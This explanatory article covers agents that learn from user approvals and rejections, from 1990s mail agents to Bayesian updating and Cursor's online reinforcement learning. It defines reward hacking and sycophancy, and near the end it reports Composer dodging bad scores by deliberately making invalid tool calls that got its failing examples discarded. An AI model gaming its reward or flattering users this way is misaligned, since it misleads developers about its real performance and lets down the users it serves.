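# AI agents that learn from what users accept and reject, and how that learning can drift

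## What is an agent that tunes itself from acceptance and rejection?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that takes actions on a person's behalf, such as filing messages, booking meetings or changing code. Some agents also adjust to that person by recording which of their proposals the person accepts or rejects, so nobody has to write down a rule.

Suppose an assistant drafts a reply to each email a project manager receives. She sends the draft unchanged, edits it first, or deletes it and writes her own. After a few weeks, the drafts open with "Hi" instead of "Dear" and run to three lines instead of ten, though she asked for neither change. Each sent, edited or deleted draft was an acceptance signal, meaning any record that a user kept, approved, edited, rejected or undid something the agent proposed or did. The assistant used these signals as evidence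 of her taste.

Products that promise this kind of adjustment reached a wide public in 2026. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2), OpenAI says of its assistants, called dots, "They learn what matters to you, get things done your way". Siegler (2026), an investor who tests these services, reports in *Profoundly Proactive* that Meta's rival assistant, Muse, was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch. Siegler also reports that the services monitor a user's inbox, calendar and to-do list and sometimes suggest actions of their own.

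### The loop and its vocabulary

The agent repeats four steps: it makes a proposal, observes the reaction, draws an inference from it, and adjusts. The first two steps require little more than record-keeping. The assistant stores its draft, then the version the manager finally sent.

Working out what a user wants from a deleted line takes more inference than working it out from an instruction. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) separates explicit preferences, which users specify directly, from implicit ones, which an agent must infer from behaviour or context. An instruction such as "always tell clients about delays" is a stated goal. A deleted greeting is implicit feedback, which is evidence about a user's wishes that comes from behaviour rather than from an instruction or an answer to a question. Whatever the agent concludes from that evidence is an inferred preference.

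*DoubleAgents* (2025), a research system that plans outreach and drafts the emails for it, shows one way to infer a user's preferences from their edits. After the user edits a draft, the system has a language model compare the two versions and briefly summarize the difference. In the example supplied with the model's instructions, the user changed "Best regards," to "Thanks," in a first message to a contact about available dates. The system instructs the model to learn only from changes of format and style, and to ignore changes of content such as a corrected date. Without this filter, the assistant could mistake a one-off correction for a general preference.

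For the last step, adjustment, many developers use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves behaviour by trial and reward. An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, and here the policy is usually a language model. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. A developer might score a draft 1 if the manager sends it unchanged, 0.5 if she edits it and 0 if she deletes it. Suppose the policy opens half its drafts formally, and formal drafts score 0.4 on average while informal ones score 0.8. The expected reward is then 0.6. If training shifts the policy to nine informal drafts in ten, the expected reward rises to 0.76, and no one has to state that the manager likes informal email.

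People react to only a small part of what a model could write, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would react to a draft no one has seen. They then train the policy on those predictions.

This kind of reward measures what the manager did with a draft, which is not quite the same as whether the draft served her. She may send drafts unedited more often when they leave out an awkward delay. A policy that learns to omit delays will then score well but defeat her stated goal. Raising the reward in a way its designers did not want is called reward hacking. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, can arise in the same way. If she asks whether an angry reply is too harsh, and a reassuring answer earns a thumbs-up more often than an honest one, training on thumbs-up will favour reassurance.

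### What the agent can adjust

A developer can let the reactions change three things, and the choice decides who feels the effect.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output. Many users normally share one set of weights, so training on the manager's deletions along with everyone else's changes the drafts that other users receive. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains on its users' reactions this way.

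The agent can instead keep a preference memory, which is a set of notes about one user that it rereads in later sessions. A note such as "short replies, no 'Dear'" affects only that user's drafts. A related method adapts within a single session. *Interaction as Intelligence* (2025) describes a research assistant that treats a user's reworded queries, choice of web pages and edits to reports as reward signals, and adapts to them through the text the model is currently working from. The term "reward" can therefore apply even when an agent's weights stay fixed.

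Finally, the agent has a confidence threshold, the level of certainty it needs before it suggests something or acts without asking. Lowering the threshold doesn't change the drafts, but the assistant may start sending some of them by itself.

### Origins in the 1990s

Confidence thresholds are the oldest of these mechanisms. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993), from the MIT Media Laboratory, presented two prototypes, one for email and one for a meeting calendar, that learned by "looking over the shoulder" of the user. Earlier agents depended on rules that users wrote or knowledge that engineers entered by hand. Maes and Kozierok argued that an agent could do without both if the user's behaviour was repetitive and the repeated habits differed between users.

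Pattie Maes brought the approach to a broader readership in the article "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload" (1994). *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes on the article, lists four sources of such an agent's competence: watching and imitating the user, positive and negative feedback, explicit instructions, and advice from other agents.

The mail prototype stored every situation it observed together with what the user did. It described a situation by features such as the sender, the words in the subject line and whether the user had replied. When a new message arrived, the agent computed its distance from each stored situation, giving more weight to features that had predicted the user's actions well in the past. It then took the closest few situations, for example five, and scored each action that occurred among them by adding up 1/distance. The action with the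 highest score became the prediction. A second formula gave the agent's confidence in it:

$$\text{confidence} = \left(1 - \frac{d_p / n_p}{d_o / n_o}\right) \times \frac{n_p + n_o}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of situations the agent consults. Of these, $n_p$ lie within a set distance and share the predicted action, the closest at distance $d_p$. The symbols $n_o$ and $d_o$ are the same quantities for all other actions. Suppose the manager filed three of the five most similar messages under "Suppliers", the closest at distance 0.2, and one under "Legal" at distance 0.6. The fifth is too far away to count. The confidence is then (1 − 0.067/0.6) × 4/5, or about 0.71.

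The agent compared that number with two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold it offered a suggestion, and above the higher "do-it" threshold it acted without prior approval and kept a record for the user to inspect. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the supplier's message would produce a suggestion. Users set both thresholds for each kind of action, so they could require more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse.

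This design already treated rejection as indirect feedback when the user ignored a suggestion and did something else. Maes and Kozierok extended the idea to behaviour as slight as reading messages in a different order from the one the agent had listed. The agent also deleted its oldest examples once its memory was full, partly to keep up with changing habits. Their published results came from simulated users. Seven calendar agents worked through several months' worth of meeting problems and learned to make mostly correct predictions, with low confidence in almost all the wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok expected learning to be slower with real people because they are less consistent.

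An agent with two thresholds has nothing useful to do when the evidence is evenly split. Fleming and Cohen (1998), in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, give the example of a message from David Fleming with the subject "Hockey pool". The user files David's messages in one folder and hockey messages in another, so the two actions score almost the same, 2.272 and 2.201. An agent of the MIT design would have very low confidence and probably do nothing. Fleming and Cohen's agent could ask the user, if the case for asking exceeded a "bother" threshold, also set by the user. They also wanted the agent to compare its predictions with what the user did and suggest when the thresholds should change.

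In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research used decision theory to choose when software should act, ask the user or do nothing. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* sets out twelve principles, which include weighing the costs and benefits of automated action, asking the user to resolve key uncertainties, and continuing to learn by observation. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software may take the next step. The test case was LookOut, an addition to Microsoft Outlook that read the message on screen, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and could open the calendar or fill in an appointment.

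Let $p$ be the probability that the user has the goal in question. Each option has one value if she has the goal and another if she does not, and its expected value is the average of the two, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$. The software picks the option with the highest expected value. For an assistant that might send the manager's reply by itself, the values could look like this:

| Option | She wants the reply sent | She does not |
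|---|---|---|
| Send it | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask her | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Asking becomes better than doing nothing when $p$ exceeds about 0.29, the point where $0.8 + 0.1p = 1 - 0.6p$. Sending becomes better than asking when $p$ exceeds about 0.89, where $p = 0.8 + 0.1p$. The assistant should therefore ask when the probability is between 0.29 and 0.89. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and that failing to help does more harm when she is in a hurry, which lowers it.

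LookOut's developers first trained its classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. After that, if the user opened the calendar within a set time after reading a message, LookOut stored the message as relevant and used it in later training. This changed the estimate of $p$ but not the thresholds, which the designers or the user had set. An agent can therefore begin to act unasked either because its estimate has risen or because its threshold has fallen, and the user sees the same behavior in both cases.

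### Four meanings of "preference drift"

In the literature on these agents, "drift" refers to several different problems. Suppose the manager sent nine out of ten drafts unchanged in March, but only six out of ten in June.

She may have changed. In April she moved to a team that deals with lawyers, and she now wants full sentences and formal closings. This is natural preference change, a change in what the user wants that the agent did not cause. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition as ways it happens. *PEARL* (2026) also uses "drift" in this sense, and tests a learning method under what it calls preference drift. In one simulation, three quarters of the users moved towards the opposite of their original preferences over three rounds of training and then stayed there. Every method lost reward while the users were changing.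 PEARL kept trying alternatives, and its reward recovered from 0.589 to 0.641 once the users had settled. It finished 3.6 points ahead of a "greedy" competitor.

The user's preferences may also stay the same while the assistant's picture of her becomes wrong. In March, its notes recorded that she likes slightly shorter emails to one supplier. The assistant has summarised its notes several times since, and they now record that she wants very short emails. This is profile drift, a growing error in the agent's picture of the user. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar case, in which repeated summaries distort the strength of a preference, to illustrate what it calls memory drift. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses the term "persona drift" for a model that moves away from what the user intends as the conversation grows. According to that paper,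 the difficulty is deciding whether each new observation should change the picture of the user, leave it unchanged or be kept separate from it.

Another possibility is that the shared model changed while she and the notes stayed the same. In that case, the developer retrained the model in May on the reactions of all its users, most of whom send warm, effusive drafts more readily than dry ones, and everyone's drafts became effusive, including hers. This is behaviour drift, a gradual change in how a shared model treats all its users, caused by training on their feedback. The average acceptance rate may well have risen while hers fell.

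The remaining sense is induced preference change, a change in what the user wants that the agent's own actions caused. It would not show up as a fall in the acceptance rate. The manager used to write long, friendly replies to clients. For a year the assistant offered brisk ones, which she sent because rewriting them was a nuisance. She now finds her own old emails wordy, and her acceptance rate has risen. Such a change need not be harmful. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible preference change from outright manipulation.

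Separating the preference changes a system causes from those that would have happened anyway requires a comparison with a hypothetical case. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) compares how preferences develop under a given policy with how they would have developed under a baseline policy, and proposes limits on both the total difference and its speed. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses as its ideal the preferences a user would develop if she were "omniscient" and had full control over how they evolved. It also warns against penalising every change, because a system could then do well by keeping her preferences static. Both comparisons have to be estimated, because the user's sent folder holds only the emails she wrote with the assistant switched on.

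## What does an acceptance reveal about what the user wants?

When the project manager sends a short draft unchanged, she may like short emails, or she may have had no time to write a longer one. The assistant cannot tell which from the click alone, but it can calculate how much the click should change its estimate, usually with Bayes' rule. This rule raises or lowers the probability of each hypothesis according to how likely the click would be if that hypothesis were true.

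Suppose the assistant starts with a 50% belief that she prefers short emails. If she does, she accepts a short draft with probability 0.9. If she does not, she still accepts it with probability 0.6, because rewriting takes time. After three acceptances in a row the belief stands at about 77%:

$$P(\text{prefers short}\mid\text{3 acceptances})=\frac{0.5\times0.9^3}{0.5\times0.9^3+0.5\times0.6^3}\approx0.77$$

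A rejection shifts the agent's belief more than an acceptance does. If a user rejects a short draft with probability 0.1 when she likes short emails and 0.4 when she does not, a single rejection lowers the agent's belief that she likes them from 50% to 20%. Three acceptances and one rejection leave it at about 46%, slightly below where it began.

How much an acceptance reveals depends on the ratio between the probability that the user accepts something she likes and the probability that she accepts something she doesn't. This ratio can be close to one even when the acceptance rate is high. For example, a user who approves nearly everything might accept short drafts with probability 0.95 if she likes them and 0.93 if she doesn't. If the agent starts with a 50% belief that she likes short drafts, three acceptances raise it to only about 52%, and she would have to accept about 57 in a row to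 raise it to 77%.

### Where the probabilities come from

Figures such as 0.9 and 0.6 depend on a model of how people choose. Most work in this area assumes that people are noisily rational, also called Boltzmann-rational: they usually pick what they value most, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If $C$ is the set of options and $r(c)$ is the value a person places on option $c$, the probability of choosing $c$ is

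$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably a person chooses options she values more. At zero she picks at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always picks the best option.

The manager can send the draft or rewrite it. With $\beta=1$, a 0.9 chance of sending means that sending is worth 2.2 points more to her than rewriting, while a 0.6 chance means it is worth only 0.4 points more. If a developer keeps those values but assumes a less careful user, with $\beta=0.5$, one rejection lowers the belief from 50% to 36% instead of 20%. With $\beta=2$, it falls to 4%. An agent whose designers overestimate how carefully people choose will therefore draw strong conclusions from an accidental rejection.

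*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies the formula by deriving it from satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. If an observer knows only that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best available option, the formula gives the choice probabilities that assume the least beyond that. A wider margin means a lower $\beta$. The model therefore already allows for "good enough" choices, but only as random error. The derivation does not cover a person who errs in the same direction every time.

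### Corrections and silence as choices

Jeon and colleagues also apply the formula to behaviour that does not look like choosing. This requires the set of options the person could have taken and a "grounding function", which translates each option into the robot behaviour it leads to. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing instead. Switching it off leads to the movement so far followed by standing still, while doing nothing leads to the whole planned movement. Whether or not they use the switch, the person is therefore choosing between these two courses of action. When a person pushes a robot arm off its path, the options are all the other pushes they could have given it.

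The same reasoning covers an email assistant that announces it will send a reply at five o'clock. If the manager saw the announcement and did not object, her silence is evidence that she preferred the reply to no reply. If she was on a flight and missed it, she made no choice. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can misjudge which options a person was choosing between, since these are only implied, and that the inference then suffers. They also suggest that the kind of feedback a person gives is itself evidence of what she wants. For example, a manager who deletes a draft she could have corrected probably objects to more than a word or two.

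Ratings also need careful interpretation. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how its performance compared with their expectations. A thumbs-up can therefore mean only that the agent did better than a user with low expectations had expected. It can also be plain politeness. To allow for expectations, their model treats a punishment as evidence that the person preferred what they had expected to what the robot did.

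The agent combines several signals by multiplying their probabilities, as in the three-acceptance example. This is valid only if the signals are independent given the person's preferences. If the manager approves three drafts in one rushed minute, the approvals are not independent, because the same rush explains all three. Together they provide little more evidence of the manager's preferences than a single approval.

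Even a careful choice reveals only how a person weighs the differences between the options. In a small navigation example, Jeon and colleagues compare two paths to the same goal, one of which crosses a rug. A person's choice between them shows whether they mind the robot crossing the rug, but not how much they care about the goal. Similarly, an assistant that opens every draft with "Hi" can collect hundreds of acceptances without learning whether the manager would have preferred "Dear", because it never showed her a draft that used it.

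### Do language models update this way?

A language model does not automatically apply Bayes' rule to a user's choices. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can make it do so. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then saw which one a simulated user chose. The user's choices followed hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. The researchers compared the model's recommendations with those of an assistant that applied Bayes' rule exactly.

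Without special training, Gemma-2 9B, a small open model, matched the ideal assistant's recommendations at close to the chance rate of one in three. A version trained on the users' true choices matched them 69% of the time. A version trained on the recommendations themselves matched them 84% of the time, even though they are sometimes wrong. This measure favours the version trained to copy the ideal assistant, but the two versions' errors also differed. When the version trained on recommendations was wrong, it gave the ideal assistant's last choice an average probability of 17%, compared with 26% for the version trained on true choices.

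Agreement fell for both trained versions when the researchers replaced three of the user's five choices with random ones. The simulated users were otherwise ideal, because they always picked the flight they valued most and never changed their minds. The models were also small, so the result is weak evidence about how much training the largest current models would need.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

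In the choice formula, $\beta$ and $r$ appear only as a product. A manager who likes short emails and has a $\beta$ of 1 therefore behaves the same as one who dislikes them but has a $\beta$ of −1, which means she tends to pick what she likes least. No number of sent emails can distinguish the two. Most people would rule out the second manager, but they would be relying on their assumptions about people, not on the emails she sent.

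Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They split a person into a reward function, which holds what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. More observation does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer can perfectly predict everything the person will do. The resulting losses can in principle be large, because whatever an agent does, its loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour is at least half the worst possible loss.

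Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner together. Putting a minus sign in front of both takes very little extra code, so "she wants short emails and chooses well" and "she wants long emails and chooses as badly as possible" are about equally simple. Some empty explanations are also close to the minimum length, such as that she wants nothing and follows a fixed script, or that she wants only to do exactly what she does.

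The paper also argues that any sensible account of a person must be more complex than these empty ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. This is a conjecture with qualitative support, and it is the weakest part of the paper. An account can be very complicated and still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour. Even if the conjecture is false, the problem of the minus sign remains.

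For an email assistant, the practical damage is smaller than the theorem suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that observation cannot supply. They hope that a few modest ones will be enough, given plenty of data. People often agree when they judge one another's irrationality, which suggests that they already share such assumptions. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive is one of them, and it rules out the perverse manager but not the manager who accepts whatever arrives before her first coffee. Her errors all point the same way, so an agent that treats them as random will mistake this habit for a preference.

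The agent can learn faster by asking directly. If the manager's answer to "Do you prefer short emails?" is right 19 times out of 20, one yes raises the agent's belief that she does from 50% to 95%. With acceptance probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the same change would take eight accepted short drafts in a row, and for the user who approves nearly everything it would take 139.

An agent can learn more about what a user wants from some questions than from others. Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, found that language models ask uninformative questions on their own. Their algorithm picks questions by how much the answers should reduce the model's uncertainty, and in a simplified shopping task it gave better results with fewer interactions. *Value of Information* (2026) describes a flight-booking agent that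 estimates the probability of each possible preference from the user's past choices, then writes one multiple-choice question about a single aspect of what the user wants.

An answer is still behaviour, so interpreting it also requires an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values change with the order of the questions. But assuming that the manager roughly knows what she likes, and will say so, is easier to defend than assuming that every click reflects a considered judgement.

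### How much attention is behind an approval?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of its requests for permission to run a command or change a file. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the acceptance rate at 97%. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. The form of the request evidently matters, and a reaction to a plan probably carries more information about what the user wants than a reaction to a single command.

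Most commands are routine, so even an attentive user would approve most of them. To find out how much users check, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

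Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how informative these approvals are. If people approve 97% of ordinary commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is harmless by only 1.12. Late in a session the factor drops to 1.02, the same as for the hypothetical user who approves nearly everything. A refusal is far more informative because it multiplies the odds of danger by about 4.5. The calculation mixes real users with testers, who were not working on their own code and had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing these approval requests with an automated check. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% within the same study is hard to explain without fatigue.

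Haste has a similar effect in the email example. Suppose being late for a meeting raises the value of sending a draft, relative to rewriting it, by two points, whatever the manager's taste. The choice formula then gives acceptance probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.92, and three acceptances justify a belief of only 55%. An assistant that still assumes 0.9 and 0.6 would reach 77% from the same three clicks.

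A user's silence changes meaning as they gain experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions found that experienced users more often let the agent work without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often. If experienced users are watching and ready to step in, a step they leave alone may be better evidence of consent than a beginner's reflexive approval.

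An agent can also read too much into an approval. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real actions in which Claude Code went beyond what its user wanted, and the check let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but treated something in the session as consent to it. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, which isn't permission to overwrite the change's history. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, but Anthropic says a single approval doesn't establish a pattern.

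### Praise and complaints in chat

Written reactions hold more detail than a click, but they bring their own difficulties. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines two large collections of real conversations: LMSYS, where people mostly came to compare models, and WildChat, where they used a free chatbot for everyday tasks. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Later in a conversation, more than half the messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative and praise was rare. The negative feedback was typically a rephrased request, a correction or a demand for missing detail.

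The praise was also not fully trustworthy. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS they were also of the lowest quality, and many came from users who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did.

Much of the feedback is missed before any learning starts. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to pick out the messages that contained feedback, it found 36% of them, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

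Liu and colleagues then used the feedback to train two small models. Rewarding praised answers and discouraging criticised ones gave mixed results. For Vicuna-7B, training on LMSYS feedback left the score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, unchanged at 6.09. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, the score fell from 26.0 to 21.3. They also had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers, either from scratch or using the user's complaint. Vicuna scored higher on MT-Bench after training on the rewrites that used the complaint than after training on those written from scratch (6.68 against 6.53), but lower on WildBench (24.5 against 28.7). One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows the requests less closely.

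Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that user feedback is too noisy to use. They had two models revise faulty answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model resolved the complaint in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it did not, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. They attribute feedback's poor reputation to researchers' use of language models as judges. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

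The figures from real conversations are uncertain because the automatic test of whether a revision had resolved the complaint agreed only weakly with human annotators. Agreement was high on a second set of answers, in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had planted errors. On that set, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. A complaint clearly helps to repair the answer it is about. This is compatible with the finding of Liu and colleagues, who asked whether complaints make a model better at answering other people's questions.

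Don-Yehiya and colleagues give one reason why the two can differ. The language model they used as a filter classified only 47.9% of the complaints as ones that should affect the answer to everyone who asks the same question. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. Such a remark doesn't help correct a shared model, but it may be very useful to a personal agent.

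### A passing interest or a lasting taste

A user who asks for a vegan recipe may be vegan, or may only be cooking for a vegan guest. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* distinguishes a user's momentary intent, which shows in the current session, from relatively stable traits, which emerge over a longer history. The survey adds that preferences about tone and style often hold across tasks, while interests in particular topics vary more with the situation. An agent therefore has some reason to generalise more readily when a user deletes a greeting than when a user asks for a recipe.

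In the email example, suppose the manager has a product launch in two weeks and may want short emails only until then. The assistant could split its initial 50% probability that the manager prefers short emails equally between a lasting preference and a temporary one. Both predict the same behaviour before the launch, so three acceptances raise each from 25% to about 39%. An assistant with no category for temporary preferences mistakenly assigns the whole 77% to a lasting one.

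Evidence from after the launch can correct this, but further acceptances before it cannot, because they support both explanations equally. If the manager rejects one short draft after the launch, the first assistant's belief in a lasting preference drops from 39% to 14%, while the second assistant's is still at 46%.

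## How do acceptances and rejections change a model's weights?

An assistant that applies Bayes' rule keeps an explicit estimate of what the manager wants. Developers who train a model's weights on user reactions usually don't keep such an estimate. They turn each reaction into a reward and adjust the weights so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. The model may still form something like a belief about users, but nobody can look it up, and the model applies the same belief to everyone who uses it.

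Cursor, the AI code editor, has described this kind of training in some detail. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion, or carries on typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report more than 400 million requests a day in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Cursor's accounts of its training predate SpaceX's purchase of the company, which was completed in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). By the end of November, the product had become Grok Build, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

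### When Tab should show nothing

A wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer, and sometimes no model could predict what they will do next. One remedy is a separate filter. Jackson and colleagues describe the filter that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used in 2022. It scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to show nothing, so it added a penalty for interruptions to the reward.

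In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when $p$, its chance of acceptance, exceeds 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A model that maximises this reward will therefore show the first and withhold the second.

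The same construction works for any threshold $t$, with a reward of $1-t$ for an acceptance and $-t$ for a rejection. At a threshold of 25%, one accepted suggestion offsets three rejected ones. Choosing the threshold means judging how disruptive an unwanted suggestion is, and Cursor made that judgement for all its users. Users of the 1990s mail agent could adjust its thresholds themselves, but changing Tab's threshold requires more training because it is part of what the weights have learned. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

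### The policy gradient

A reward measures how well an output did, but a developer still has to work out which way to move the weights. Policy gradient methods do this. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights, $s$ for the situation (here the state of the code), $a$ for the model's output and $R(s,a)$ for the reward. The policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each output in each situation. If $J(\theta)$ is the average reward, and each suggestion counts as a separate decision, then

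$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. The update takes an output the model produced, finds the weight change that would make it more likely, multiplies that change by the reward, and averages the results over many outputs. An acceptance makes the suggestion more likely next time, and a rejection makes it less likely. The same update works for any reaction a product can log, including the heart reactions Meta has trained on.

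The simplest case has one situation, one possible suggestion and one weight. If the model shows the suggestion with probability $q=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the formula reduces to $q(1-q)(p-0.25)$. For a model that shows the suggestion half the time, this is 0.0375 when $p$ is 40%, so training makes the suggestion more frequent. When $p$ is 10%, it is −0.0375, so the suggestion becomes rarer. Nobody has to estimate $p$, because the updates from individual acceptances and rejections average out to the formula's value. Jackson and colleagues presume that the model develops some internal estimate of $p$, or at least of whether it exceeds 25%, but they leave that to training.

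The factor $q(1-q)$ also makes the gradient small when the model rarely shows a suggestion. If the model shows it only 1% of the time, the gradient for the 40% case shrinks to about 0.0015, a twenty-fifth of its earlier size. Users cannot accept suggestions they don't see, so a model that has wrongly learned to show nothing in some situation collects very little evidence of its mistake, and training corrects it slowly.

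### Why the training data must be fresh

The average in the formula runs over outputs of the current model. After a single update, the stored reactions belong to the previous version.

Suppose the old model suggested a single line 90% of the time and a whole function 10% of the time, and several updates have reversed those shares. Of 1,000 stored suggestions from the old model, only about 100 are whole functions, so most of the reactions are to something the new model rarely suggests. A developer can correct for this by giving each reaction to a function a weight of 9 and each reaction to a single line a weight of 1/9. But an accidental rejection of a function then also counts nine times, and reweighting can't supply reactions to suggestions the old model never made.

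Training data is called on-policy when it comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. To get more of it from users, a company has to release each new version and record how users respond. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. Without pauses, Cursor would release 12 to 16 versions a day, each receiving 25 to 33 million requests. A programmer who uses Tab all day may therefore work with several versions without being told. Jackson and colleagues say that most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid raters, and release a named model every few months.

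*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), by RLinf, which makes an open training framework, describes a reproduction of this loop. In RLinf's editor plugin, pressing Tab counts as an acceptance. Making any other edit, or letting ten seconds pass without pressing Tab, counts as a rejection, even if the programmer is still reading the suggestion. RLinf had too few real users to train on, so it had a language model score the completions instead. After training, a small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above the 6.5 of a model about twenty times its size. Because the test also used a language model's scores, the result is weak evidence of what programmers would accept.

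### Fewer interruptions, about as many acceptances

Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

Cursor does not give the original acceptance rate, but 30% will do for illustration:

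| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 79 |
| Accepted | 30 | 30.3 |
| Rejected | 70 | 48.7 |
| Total reward (simplified version) | 5.0 | 10.6 |

The reward more than doubles while the number of accepted suggestions barely changes. Nearly all the gain comes from interrupting programmers less often. Cursor intended this, and programmers may well value it, but the gain isn't evidence that the model writes better code. A high acceptance rate alone wouldn't be evidence either, since a model can raise its rate by offering only the most obvious completions.

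### Composer, and two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, reads files, runs commands and makes edits across a whole project, so a single key press no longer captures the user's reaction. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor extended the method to Composer in 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the weights, runs tests to catch regressions, and releases the updated model. The cycle takes about five hours.

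In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest and were reported without margins of error, and the faster responses could explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than whether the user accepted it, because a user may accept an edit and then delete it.

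Composer also learned two unintended ways to avoid a bad score during training. The first involved tool calls, the structured requests an agent makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail.

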